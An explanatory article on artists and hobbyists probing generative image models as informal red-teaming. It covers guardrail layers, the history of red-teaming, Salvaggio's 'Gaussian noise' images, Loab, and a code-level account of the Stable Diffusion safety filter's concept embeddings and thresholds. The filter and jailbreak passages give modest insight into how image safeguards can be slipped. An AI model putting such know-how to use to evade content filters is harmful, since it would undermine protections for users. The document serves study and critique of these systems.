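# Creative misuse of generative models by artists and hackers as informal red-teaming

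## What creative misuse, guardrails and red-teaming are

Creative misuse is the use of a system against its intended purpose, either to make something or to expose how the system works. With generative models, which produce images or text from a written request (a prompt), it usually means that an artist or hobbyist looks for inputs that make the model fail in a revealing way. The companies that build these models also look for failures, by having testers act as adversaries, a practice called red-teaming. The two activities have overlapped since about 2022, with artists showing work at hacker conventions and members of the public competing to break chatbots. How much this unofficial testing reveals about a model's robustness depends on what the testers broke, but people use the same few words for quite different failures.

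### Creative misuse

The Algorithmic Resistance Research Group, or ARRG!, uses the phrase to describe its work. Its founder, Eryk Salvaggio, is an artist and researcher who makes images, music and video with generative systems. In August 2023 he presented work at DEF CON with two other members: Caroline Sinders, an artist and machine-learning design researcher, and Steph Maj Swanson, a multimedia artist also known as Supercomposite. DEF CON, held every year in Las Vegas, is the world's largest hacker convention. Its AI Village is a community of hackers and data scientists who teach the public about the use and abuse of AI in security and privacy.

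The Algorithmic Resistance Research Group's exhibition statement, *ARRG!* (2023), presents its members as "a loosely knit cohort of artists" who misuse generative AI, machine learning and other automated data analysis. They deliberately confuse these systems, subvert them, or move their outputs into a new context, and they want the results to show both the machinery and its social and political surroundings. Only some of this work can count as evidence about how a model behaves. Salvaggio's attempts to make image generators draw pure noise probe a model, but Sinders's film about an abandoned oil rig in Louisiana addresses climate change, and Swanson's deepfake film about the AI Village is satire.

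Salvaggio explained creative misuse to the DEF CON audience using *Autonomous Trap 001* (2017), a work by the British artist James Bridle. Bridle poured two rings of salt, one inside the other, around a car near Mount Parnassus in Greece. The outer ring was dashed and the inner one solid. In road markings, this means a driver may cross from the dashed side but not from the solid side. A car that obeys the markings can therefore drive in but cannot leave "without breaking its own programming", as Science Gallery London's *Autonomous Trap 001* puts it. Bridle needed only a few kilos of salt and an understanding of the rule to make the trap, without access to any software.

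Bridle told the interviewer for Vice's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars* that the car in the pictures was a research vehicle for a home-built project, and that no actual self-driving car had been available. Hunter-Hart's *This Artist Explains How to “Trap” a Self-Driving Car With Witchcraft* likewise calls the work a concept piece with a car that only seems autonomous. Both accounts contradict Salvaggio's talk, published in his newsletter, Cybernetic Forests, as *The Algorithmic Resistance Research Group (ARRG!)*, which says that the car is stuck in the circle and that an update later fixed the problem. It is hard to see what an update could have fixed, since no manufacturer's car was in the circle. The trap is a sharp argument about how a rule-following machine might fail, but it is not a test result, and that distinction matters whenever someone cites an artwork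 as proof of a weakness.

People were learning how systems work by breaking them long before generative AI. Glitch artists corrupt files and devices and use the errors as material. Hackers, in the sense of the word that developed at MIT in the 1960s and 1970s, explore the limits of a machine "in a spirit of playful cleverness", a phrase that Broad (2024) applies to artists in *Using Generative AI as an Artistic Material*. One of his examples is Mario Klingemann's series *Neural Glitch*. Klingemann randomly altered, deleted or swapped the weights of trained networks, the numbers that store what a network has learned, so that the damage showed in the pictures. Philipp Schmitt left the weights unchanged and gave blank images to models that translate photographs into line drawings and back. He then fed each output back into the same model many times, until detailed structures appeared that nobody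 had put in. Klingemann's method requires a copy of the model, but a user of a commercial generator can only work through the prompt, and the developer's guardrails stand between that prompt and the finished picture.

### The path of one request

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from producing unwanted output. Most commercial systems combine several. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a poster for the school production of *Macbeth*, with a bloodstained dagger on a table. The request is harmless, but any of the guardrails could still interfere with it.

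The first step is commonly an input filter, a separate classifier that scores the text and blocks it if the score is too high. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI's April 2026 system card (a developer's public account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards), describes a system that runs classifiers on each request before it reaches the image model and refuses any request they flag as violating policy. A classifier may flag a sentence as a threat because it contains "blood", "dagger" and "school", and may give a harmful request in mild words a score low enough to pass.

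Developers also place instructions ahead of the user's text, usually out of sight, on what the model should produce and what it should decline. An instruction written too broadly, such as one against weapons in anything to do with children, would rule out the poster. An instruction can also fail to stop what it was meant to stop, because the model processes it as text alongside the user's, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow the developer over the user.

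Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer trains it on examples of requests it should decline, and the model generalises from them. Because it learns a tendency to refuse rather than a set of fixed rules, it may decline a harmless request about a stage dagger or comply with a harmful request unlike any in the examples.

If the poster request survives all this, the image generator draws it, and here something else can go wrong that has nothing to do with safety: the dagger has two hilts, or the title reads "Macbteh". Last comes the output filter, which examines the picture. In the system that OpenAI describes in *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, a card of September 2026, a single monitor does the checking on both sides of the generator. The monitor is a model trained to reason about content policies and the intent behind a prompt. It checks all text and images on their way in and the finished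 picture before the user sees it. It could mistake stage blood for gore, or miss real gore in an unfamiliar style. (Details like these date fast; OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for Images 2.6.)

Stacking guardrails stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, because any single layer can block a request. Suppose, for example, that each of four layers misses 30 percent of harmful requests and wrongly stops 3 percent of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, only 0.8 percent of harmful requests get through (0.3⁴), but the system blocks about 11.5 percent of harmless ones (1 − 0.97⁴). Real layers do not err independently, since one odd phrasing can cause several classifiers to fail at once, so the protection is likely to be weaker than this.

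OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) shows the same trade-off in the company's image generator. OpenAI turned thousands of conversations by outside red-teamers into an automated test. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system produced a violating output in 4.5 percent of cases and refused 5.9 percent of the requests that complied with policy. When OpenAI added refusals by the chat model, violations fell to 2.9 percent and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4 percent. The conversations were designed to cause trouble, so the direction of the change is more useful than the exact rates, and ordinary requests should be refused far less often.

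### Three failures with one name

Someone who says they "broke" an image generator may mean that the model malfunctioned, that a guardrail let harmful content through, or that a guardrail blocked something harmless.

A malfunction is a failure at the task itself, like the dagger with two hilts, and would occur even with every guardrail switched off. The boundary is not always clear. Salvaggio repeatedly asked image generators for a "typical British person" and got elderly white men nearly every time. Nothing crashed and no filter was involved. In his view, the system's design leads it to sort people by the captions that others have written on the internet. Whether the result counts as a malfunction depends on what one thinks the model is for.

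Safety teams worry most about guardrails that let harm through, which is the failure that jailbreaks aim for. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its guardrails should have blocked. Harmful output can also get through without much intent on the user's part. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* describes a 2026 investigation, first reported by the BBC, in which researchers slightly altered an innocuous, humorous prompt for ChatGPT's image generator. They received graphic violence and sexualised images that the altered wording had not explicitly requested. An ordinary user could plausibly trigger a similar failure by accident.

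Overblocking occurs when a guardrail blocks or hides something harmless. Salvaggio made a video, *Sensual Noise*, from abstract images that a filter had blurred as too erotic.

A stricter filter lets less harm through but increases overblocking, and a looser one does the opposite. Neither makes the model better at drawing daggers. A developer therefore can't use a count of "failures" that mixes harmful outputs, overblocking and poor drawing to decide whether to tighten the filter, loosen it or improve the model. A developer also can't judge from one blurred picture whether a filter is too strict in general, or whether it would have caught something dangerous.

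### Red-teaming, from war games to chatbots

Red-teaming began as a military practice in which some of an army's own people think as the enemy would, to find flaws in a plan before the enemy does. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) attributes the term to the US military and the colour to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in Cold War simulations. The two accounts are compatible if the US military coined the term but the colours came from Prussia. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units, and the US Army came to teach the practice at Fort Leavenworth as a remedy for groupthink.

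Computer security adopted red-teaming in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems. Security professionals distinguish it from penetration testing, which looks for exploitable weaknesses in a given target. A red team examines the whole organisation, including its people and procedures. It also works with permission. The Forge's *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming* quotes a standard definition in the field, which describes a group "authorized and organized" to imitate an adversary's attack.

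Much of the skill, though, came from people working without authorisation. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* describes how "gray hat" hackers of the late 1990s published the flaws they found to shame companies into fixing them. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of one hacker collective, L0pht, to testify on the need for stronger security. By the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders for bug reports, though most companies were still more likely to threaten hackers than reward them. Artists who probe AI models today are in roughly the same position as the gray hats were, except that many of the artists don't want to be hired.

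In 2018 *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how attackers might exploit AI, proposed red-team exercises for the technology and raised the question of what skills are needed to undermine such systems. Microsoft set up an AI red team that same year. In 2022 OpenAI used outside experts to look for bias, harassment and explicit content in its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. As red-teaming moved into AI, the term's meaning shifted. A security red team tries to get into a system it should not be able to enter, while an AI red team mostly types prompts into a system it is allowed to use, trying to produce something the developer does not want.

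This wider sense entered US policy on October 30, 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to uncover an AI system's flaws, which testers often carry out under controlled conditions and together with the developers. Those flaws included discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out that this definition went beyond security and did not strictly require an adversarial attack. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) records.

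The order's wording still helps to distinguish two kinds of practice. Formal red-teaming is adversarial testing that the developer commissions or agrees to, with a stated scope, chosen testers and a route for reporting results. Informal red-teaming is adversarial testing by artists, hobbyists or the public, at their own initiative or in an open contest. Singh and colleagues note that the people who do it often call it jailbreaking, while researchers speak of red-teaming "in the wild". The two kinds can overlap, as in the 2023 public contest at DEF CON, which had the developers' cooperation and was open to anyone who queued. Broad credits ARRG! with hosting the contest, but Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *Cultural Red Teaming*, writes that others organised it independently of the group.

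Salvaggio has called artists a "social red team" and a "cultural red team", though he knows the comparison is imperfect. A red team is ordinarily a group of trusted allies who attack a target to make it stronger. He observes that security experts treat a language model as the target of harm, while many of ARRG!'s sympathisers treat it as the source. These sympathisers have not agreed to improve anyone's product, and some object to doing so unpaid.

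Yet the older idea of red-teaming could include artists. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red-teaming has shrunk to a search for flaws in finished models, when a proper red team should start at the planning stage and ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Salvaggio wants artists to ask the same question. But a military red team reports to the commander while the plan can still change, whereas an artist usually starts using a model after its release and has no assurance that anyone at the company will look at the result.

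## Artworks as evidence: asking a diffusion model for noise

Salvaggio has been asking image generators for pictures of random noise since late 2022. The results are a good test of what an artwork can reveal about a model because he has also explained in some detail what he thinks the model was doing. One of the generators he used, Stable Diffusion, has a published design, so readers can check his explanation against it.

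### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes noise step by step until an image remains. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, a design described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A network called an autoencoder does the compressing. Its encoder turns a picture of 512 × 512 pixels into a latent, a grid of 64 × 64 cells with four numbers in each, and its decoder turns a latent back into a picture.

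Training prepares a second network, the noise predictor, to tell noise from picture. A program takes the latent of a captioned picture and mixes random noise into it:

noisy latent = a × clean latent + b × noise

As the noise level rises, the factor a falls and b rises. Suppose one number in the clean latent is 0.5, the random draw for it is −1.0, a is 0.8 and b is 0.6. The noisy value is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1.0) = −0.2. The noise predictor receives this value along with the rest of the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption, and its output should be −1.0. If the output is −0.9, the program adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared error. An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the picture. For this number, the estimate is (−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.425, close to the original 0.5. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs*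 (2021) describes Ho and colleagues training a network in this way in 2020.

The caption reaches the noise predictor through a text encoder. For this, Stable Diffusion uses the text network from CLIP, a pair of text and picture networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion*, a tutorial notebook, describes the encoder as frozen, meaning its weights stayed fixed while the noise predictor trained. The encoder has 123 million weights, and the noise predictor has 860 million. The encoded words enter the noise predictor through cross-attention, a calculation that lets each part of the picture draw more heavily on some words than on others.

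To make a new picture, the software fills a latent with random numbers. The noise predictor estimates the noise, the software removes some of it, and the cycle repeats. A rule called the sampler sets how much noise to remove at each step and whether to add any back. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, uses 30 steps. After the last step, the decoder converts the latent to pixels in a single pass.

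The prompt would have only a mild effect on all this without guidance, which pushes each step further towards the text. The noise predictor runs twice at every step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler combines the two outputs:

guided noise = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

*Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the rule in this form. If the unconditional prediction for one number is 0.20, the conditional prediction is 0.26 and w is 7.5, a common setting, the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.06 = 0.65. With w at 1 the result would be 0.26, and with w at 0 the prompt would have no effect. The method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, who trained one network for both jobs by randomly withholding the label for a picture's category during training.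 A text-to-image model needs the same training with captions in place of labels. (Their w is one lower than the w here, so their 6.5 is the same setting as 7.5.)

The guided value of 0.65 is far above both predictions that went into it. Guidance exaggerates any difference the prompt makes, however small, and *Generative Models* (2026) notes that stronger guidance brings pictures closer to the prompt but makes them less varied. A run of similar-looking outputs may therefore result partly from a high w, as well as from what the network has learned.

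### What Salvaggio got

Gaussian noise consists of random values drawn from a bell curve, and on a screen it looks like the static of an untuned television. A few lines of code can produce it. Diffusion models make images by removing noise. Salvaggio wanted to know what would happen if the image a model had to produce was itself noise, so he put the words "Gaussian noise" in the prompt.

In his DEF CON talk, published in Cybernetic Forests, he described getting odd shapes and a repeated pattern that occasionally spirals into abstract forms, rather than static. Some subjects, such as hands, came through when he added them to the prompt, and he collected hundreds of pictures of hands for his videos. He also used the noise pictures to trigger a content filter in *Sensual Noise*. He told his audience, "I don't know what's happening here, not every model does it".

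Midjourney, a commercial generator, gave him a different kind of picture than Stable Diffusion did. The technique had no effect on Public Diffusion, a later model trained on about 12 million public-domain images. When he went back to Stable Diffusion 1.5 for Cybernetic Forests' *Writing Noise into Noise, Revisited*, he said that newer samplers gave "far more boring results" and that more advanced models were also less interesting. He expected the technique to become obsolete.

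The remark about samplers is useful because a user can change the sampler without changing the trained weights. If the pictures become duller, the sampling procedure must be responsible for part of the original effect. However, Salvaggio does not name the samplers or compare their outputs. "Boring" is also a judgement about art, so it could describe a flat grey speckle even though that would be a much better response to a request for noise.

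In 2025 Salvaggio asked ChatGPT, which was then using the GPT-4o model, for an image of noise, and it returned an error message. He described this in a Paris talk that May, published as Cybernetic Forests' *Human Noise, AI Filters* (2025). When he asked why the request had failed, the chatbot replied that the image system favours visually coherent results and is not optimised for abstract mathematical patterns such as Gaussian noise. Salvaggio noted that this was the first time a model could attempt an explanation. However, a language model can write a plausible account of a failure without access to what went wrong in the image generator. The first message had mentioned only an error, and one failed request is not enough to establish whether a filter, a server fault or something else caused it.

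### Does an image recogniser check each step?

In Salvaggio's own explanation, the generator makes a rough picture and passes it to an image recogniser such as CLIP, which checks whether it matches the prompt. If the prompt is for a cat, the first picture looks little like one, so the generator has to keep revising it. But a rough picture is already noise, so the recogniser accepts it at once when the prompt is for noise. The remaining steps then sharpen the noise without drawing on anything the model has learned. Salvaggio calls this "a loophole that circumvents the training data" in *Einstein Gazing at the Water*.

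He gave a different version in Paris, in which the recogniser accepts the noise at first but begins to reject the picture as later steps add detail. The generator then adds noise back so that it can remove it again. In this version, the rejections cause the strange shapes. That contradicts the first version, in which the recogniser can never reject the picture.

Neither version matches the published design of Stable Diffusion. CLIP's text encoder processes the prompt before sampling begins, and no recogniser checks the unfinished picture to accept or reject it. The noise predictor does compare the picture with the prompt, in a sense, but it cannot accept a picture and stop changing it. It estimates the noise at every step for every prompt, using the same 860 million trained weights. Those weights were learned from the training data, so a request for noise cannot bypass that data's influence.

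The mistake is understandable, because systems like the one he describes did exist. Before Ho and Salimans, researchers steered diffusion models with a separate image classifier, whose assessment of each unfinished picture pushed the next step towards the right category. Ho and Salimans developed their method partly to remove the need for that classifier. Engineers also offered CLIP guidance as an optional extra for Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face's *CLIP Guided Stable Diffusion* shows how to add it, and Stability AI's own API reference, *Stability.ai REST API (v1)*, lists a CLIP guidance setting whose default is "NONE". That reference covers a 2023 version of the model, so the default may have been different when Salvaggio began. He made some of the pictures in DreamStudio, Stability AI's web interface, and CLIP guidance may have been on for those. Even then, CLIP would only have adjusted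 the output of the noise predictor, which would still have been using its trained weights.

His main evidence for the bypass is that the pictures look like nothing he has found under "noise" in the training data. But a diffusion model seldom reproduces the pictures it learned from, as Salvaggio explained at DEF CON using the example of flowers. Its weights hold regularities from many pictures, and an output can depend entirely on these without resembling any one picture. In an academic paper from the same year, *How to Read a Generative AI Image System*, Salvaggio (2023) wrote that noise reduction moves "always in a direction steered by datasets", which fits the published design much better than the loophole does.

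He says the technique fails on Public Diffusion because the model does not rely on CLIP, which is what his theory predicts. However, the model also had different training data and, without CLIP, would need another way of encoding the prompt. Either difference could also change what a request for noise produces. To isolate the recogniser's effect, someone would have to run one version of Stable Diffusion with CLIP guidance on and then off, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same.

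### Compression and flawed noise schedules

A rival explanation is that the autoencoder's latent is too small to encode pure noise. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each contains 786,432 numbers, while the latent has 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. Stable Diffusion Art's *How does Stable Diffusion work?* gives the same ratio. The latent can still represent a photograph because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a few numbers can summarise many. In pure noise, every value is independent of its neighbours, so no such summary is possible. Each number in the latent can be more precise than a colour value, but this doesn't help much. At 32 bits per number, the latent can hold about half a million bits, while an image of random 8-bit values can need more than six million.

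Pixel noise also consists largely of detail that the autoencoder discards. Rombach and colleagues designed it to remove fine, barely perceptible variation so that the noise predictor could work mainly on the content of the picture. This design implies that a particular field of pixel noise cannot pass through the autoencoder intact.

Compression also means that the generator starts from a random latent, not a picture of static. An answer in *Lesson 10 official topic*, on the fast.ai course forum, points out that the noise goes into the latent, whose four channels do not represent colours. The autoencoder learns what each channel encodes. The random latent is therefore different from the television static that Salvaggio asked for, although people call both "noise".

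Compression may explain the artworks, but this is still an inference. The decoder could satisfy the prompt with anything that looks like noise. Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder partly to make small patches look realistic, so it might be able to invent a convincing grain. Compression suggests why the results are not true static, but it gives no reason for their spirals or repeated patterns.

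Guidance may be part of the explanation, though this too is inference. Few training captions are likely to contain "Gaussian noise", and the images paired with those that do are probably a mix of diagrams, textures and test images. The prompt would then make only a small, poorly defined difference to the noise predictor's output, and guidance at 7.5 would magnify that difference at every step. If so, lowering the guidance scale w while keeping the same starting noise should weaken the patterns.

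Researchers have found one real fault in how Stable Diffusion handles noise. Its noise schedule, the list of values for a and b at each level, never quite reaches pure noise. Lin, Liu and colleagues calculated in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (2023) that at the last of the 1,000 training levels the mixture is 0.068 × the clean latent + 0.998 × noise. The small remainder of the latent carries the coarsest information about the picture, such as its average brightness, and the noise predictor learns to rely on it. But a user's picture starts from pure noise with an average of zero. The noise predictor treats that average as a sign of medium brightness, so the picture comes out at medium brightness. Stable Diffusion up to version 2.1 could not produce a solid black image even when a user plainly asked for one. Some popular samplers made the problem worse by skipping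 the last level, and with ten steps they began at level 901.

The flaw is a poor explanation for Salvaggio's pictures. Gaussian noise has medium brightness on average, so the flaw pushes the output towards the right brightness for the request. It may have affected the overall tone of his pictures, but it should not produce spirals. A repaired schedule also cannot be the general reason newer models are duller, because the larger model SDXL kept the flawed schedule, according to *SDXL-Lightning* (2024).

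Establishing a cause took Lin and colleagues much more work than Salvaggio's method involved. They retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a corrected schedule and three related changes, and retrained a second copy on the same data without the changes, in case extra training alone made the difference. On a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, where lower is better, the official model scored 23.76, the unchanged copy 22.96 and the corrected model 21.66. Extra training on new data accounted for 0.80 of the improvement and the corrections for a further 1.30. Given the same prompts and starting noise, the corrected model produced the black and white backgrounds that the unchanged copy could not. *One More Step* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) later addressed the problem by adding a step to the sampling, which left the trained weights unchanged.

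### Feedback loops

Salvaggio gave a system an unusual request and changed nothing else. Philipp Schmitt's loops started from a blank image and repeated the same operation, and artefacts gradually covered the picture. In *Introspections*, a series of prints from a residency at the software company Runway, Schmitt (2019) describes these artefacts as a visualisation of the model's "inner state and architecture".

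A blank canvas is a good input because whatever appears on it must come from the system. But the system includes the resizing and saving of the image between passes as well as the network, and the loop amplifies errors from all of these. Schmitt's statement explains the idea but doesn't specify which model he used or how many passes he ran. Someone else could repeat the procedure with their own model, and would probably see artefacts build up, but could not check these particular prints without those details.

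Two artists in Germany, Ting-Chun Liu and Leon-Etienne Kühr, later used the same technique on Stable Diffusion in something close to an experiment. *The purple coincidence*, which Liu wrote online as aprilcoffee, describes feeding the model's pictures back into it with no text prompt and seeing them unexpectedly turn into a purple, noisy texture. Changing the starting picture made no difference, so the pair examined the system's parts to find the source of the purple.

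In *Self-Cannibalizing AI*, Liu and Kühr (2024) ran loops of up to 100 passes on four versions of Stable Diffusion, starting from the same photograph. They used the image-to-image mode, which adds noise to an existing picture and then removes it, and a strength setting controls how much noise is added. At low strength each version settled into its own pattern, while at high strength the pictures cycled through recognisable concepts that differed from version to version. They then looped parts of the model separately. The autoencoder alone, without diffusion, produced colour shifts and patterns that reflected the structure of its network. When they left out the autoencoder and passed latents straight back to the noise predictor, the result was pure noise, repeating motifs or perfectly regular patterns, depending on the strength.

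That last result bears on Salvaggio's pictures because Liu and Kühr got repeating motifs from the noise predictor without a prompt, so a recogniser would have had nothing to compare a picture against. This kind of repetition can therefore arise without the cause Salvaggio proposes. But similar patterns can have different causes, and a loop of 100 passes differs greatly from a single request. The loops bring out effects that Liu and Kühr call nearly invisible in ordinary use, so they help locate a tendency but are a poor guide to how much it matters to someone who makes one picture.

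Liu and Kühr name the versions, the strengths and the parts they removed, so others can repeat the work. More speculatively, they worry that small losses of this kind could accumulate and degrade future models as generated pictures return to the training data. That would need separate evidence, because training a new model on a mixture of real and generated pictures is a different process from passing one picture through a finished model many times.

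### De-optimised sampling

Nick Briz, a glitch artist in Chicago, interferes with the sampler. Commercial generators choose the sampler and the number of steps for the user, but Stable Diffusion is open, so users can run it at home and deliberately choose poor settings. Briz compares this in *de-optimization* to over-compressing a video until it breaks up. In an essay for Outland, Briz describes running one denoising step, when 15 or 20 were recommended, and getting a semi-abstract landscape, warped as if seen through a tilt-shift lens.

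Lin and colleagues' analysis suggests why the picture came out like that. Pure noise contains no information about any particular picture, so the best first prediction is an average of all the pictures that fit the prompt. Later steps turn that average into a specific scene, so stopping after one step should leave something close to the average, with broad shapes and little detail. Applying this to Briz's landscape is an inference, because the analysis concerns an ideal model with a corrected schedule, but his glitch is still one of the better understood ones.

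It is also among the easiest to repeat, since anyone with a copy of the model can set the number of steps to one and see whether landscapes warp. For another picture, Briz names the version (1.5), the family of samplers and the prompt, a string of garbled characters. To recreate it exactly, someone would also need the seed, which determines the starting noise, and the remaining settings. Briz claims more broadly that ignoring the recommended settings almost always fills the picture with artefacts, and that each sampler produces its own kind, much as a damaged JPEG looks different from a damaged PNG. He gives examples but no counts. A grid of samplers and step counts, with a few dozen seeds in each cell, would test the claim.

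Briz distinguishes real glitches from images that only look like them. When he prompted OpenAI's DALL·E for "glitch art", it produced convincing digital damage, but that was what he had asked for. He borrows the designer Shay Moradi's term "glitch-alike" for such pictures. The distinction may also apply to the noise works. Briz, too, proposes asking for Gaussian noise to provoke a real glitch. But if the training data contains abstract textures captioned as noise, a generator that produces one could be working normally, and only someone who expected true static would call it broken.

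### Loab

Steph Maj Swanson's Loab is far better known than any of these works and much harder to check. In April 2022, Swanson was trying out negative prompts, which tell a generator what to steer away from. *'Haunted' AI* (Pfefferkorn and Sunde, 2023) recounts that the artist asked for the opposite of Marlon Brando and got what looked like a logo on a city skyline, with meaningless lettering. Swanson then asked for the opposite of the logo, to see whether Brando would come back, and got a haggard figure with long dark hair, reddened cheeks and blacked-out eyes. Swanson named her Loab and published the story on Twitter that September, and it spread around the world.

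The guidance formula roughly shows how a request for an opposite works. With the same two predictions as before, 0.20 without the prompt and 0.26 with it, a w of −1 gives 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14, a step away from the prompt. This step doesn't determine a particular image, because many pictures are unlike a logo. Which one appears depends on the model, the starting noise and how the software applies negative weights. A person's face is an odd but possible result.

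Swanson made two stronger claims: that the generator reproduced Loab more easily than most celebrities, and that Loab persisted when Swanson combined her picture with others, often in scenes of gore. The first claim is about frequency, but Swanson published no count of attempts for Loab or for any celebrity. The second is less surprising because Swanson was supplying Loab's picture, or an image derived from it, as part of the input. Stronger evidence would be Loab appearing repeatedly for people who had never given the generator her image. Whether a picture contains Loab is also a matter of judgment, and a viewer who is looking for her red cheeks may well find them. Pfefferkorn and Sunde find the original figure highly androgynous and argue that viewers fitted it into old stories about haunted machines and frightening women.

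Others cannot settle any of this by repeating the experiment, because Swanson has never revealed which program produced the pictures. *What I Learned from Loab*, the page for Swanson's talk at a German hacker congress, refers only to "certain AI image synthesis models". In *DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo :: -1*, Blursed, a user of Hugging Face's forum, described trying Swanson's prompt in a demonstration version of Stable Diffusion, failed to find Loab and concluded that the story was highly suspect. But Blursed also noticed that the demonstration ignored the negative weight and simply drew the logo, so the attempt did not test the claim. Another user insisted that Swanson had used Midjourney and invented the whole thing, but gave no evidence for either claim. A new attempt would be hard to interpret, because Loab's name and face have spread widely online since 2022 and a recent model might produce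 her because it trained on her pictures.

None of this is a reason to accuse Swanson of making Loab up. In an interview with the Taipei Times (2024), the artist called it "very addictive to keep pushing that button", and someone who presses it often enough will get strange images. The pictures exist, and Swanson's account of the first steps is specific, but nobody else can reproduce the pictures from it.

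### What one picture can establish

A genuine output proves that a system produced it at least once. If a developer believes that a model will always draw what the user asks for, one of Salvaggio's spirals refutes that belief, whatever caused the spiral. The noise pictures show a malfunction in the sense used earlier, or at least a mismatch with what the user wanted. They don't test whether a guardrail would stop harmful content, though *Sensual Noise* comes closer to doing so.

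A single picture is weak evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose an artist runs a prompt 1,000 times and something extraordinary happens, on average, once in 1,000 runs. The artist has a 63 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and will naturally exhibit that picture and discard the rest. A gallery visitor can't distinguish this from a behaviour that occurs every time. Selecting the best results is part of making art, but estimating a frequency requires at least a count of the rejected pictures.

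The cause is even harder to infer from a picture, because different mechanisms can produce the same spiral. Salvaggio inferred from his results that the system contains a recogniser, but the published design has none. Compression and guidance fit the design better, but nobody has shown that they produced these patterns. The easiest next step would be to pass an image of real Gaussian noise through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, with no prompt and no diffusion. This would not explain the spirals, but it would help test whether compression prevents the model from producing noise. If the output still looks like static, compression is not the obstacle. If the output is smeared, compression becomes a more likely obstacle, although some other latent might still decode to convincing static.

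## Testing image safety filters: artworks, code inspection and crowdsourced prompts

While collecting his pictures of noise, Salvaggio noticed that a safety filter had blurred many of them as sensitive. He added the words "Human Sensuality" to the prompt, gathered more blurred pictures and made them into a silent video in which each one gradually turns into the next. In *Sensual Noise* (2023), he writes that the pictures clearly "represent nothing", but that viewers who know they are forbidden will search them for something erotic.

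A filter makes a false positive when it hides a harmless picture. One false positive shows that the filter can misfire, but not how often, because Salvaggio published no count of the noise pictures that the filter didn't hide. It also doesn't show whether the filter misses explicit pictures, which would be false negatives.

Even the false positives are partly inferred. If the service showed Salvaggio only the blurred version of an image, he had to judge its content from the clear images that the same prompt produced. That is reasonable for plain "Gaussian noise", but adding a mention of human sensuality may well push the generator towards skin tones and curves, so a blurred image could have contained more than noise. The extra words also make it harder to tell what triggered the filter, because a closed service may score the prompt, the image or both, and the user sees the same blur in each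 case.

In his statement, Salvaggio names the model, Stable Diffusion, but not the service. He may have used DreamStudio, where he made some of the noise pictures. Whichever service he used, he could see what the filter blurred but not the rule it applied.

### How the open-source filter worked

Stable Diffusion's public code included a safety filter that its developers had not documented. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out how it operated by reading the code. The filter checks only the finished image, not the prompt.

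First, CLIP's picture network converts the picture into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The embeddings of a picture and a matching caption point in similar directions, so the embedding of the word "nude" should be fairly close to those of nude pictures. The filter stores 17 embeddings of words and phrases like this, and measures how close the picture is to each one by cosine similarity:

similarity = (picture · concept) / (length of picture × length of concept)

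The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If the picture's similarity to any concept is above that concept's threshold, the software replaces the picture with a black rectangle.

Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 768. A photograph of a beach has the embedding (2, 3, 6), and one of the stored concepts is (6, 3, −2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 9 − 12 = 9. Each embedding has a length of √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7, so the similarity is 9 / (7 × 7), or about 0.184. If the threshold for that concept is 0.19, and the similarities to the other 16 concepts are also below their thresholds, the filter lets the photograph through.

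The filter also has a stricter mode. Before checking the 17 concepts, it compares the picture with three "special care" concepts that describe young children. A match adds 0.01 to the picture's score for each of the 17. If the beach photograph includes a child, its score rises from 0.184 to 0.194 and the filter blacks it out. The stricter rule is sensible, but the example shows that a difference of 0.01 can decide whether a picture is shown or hidden.

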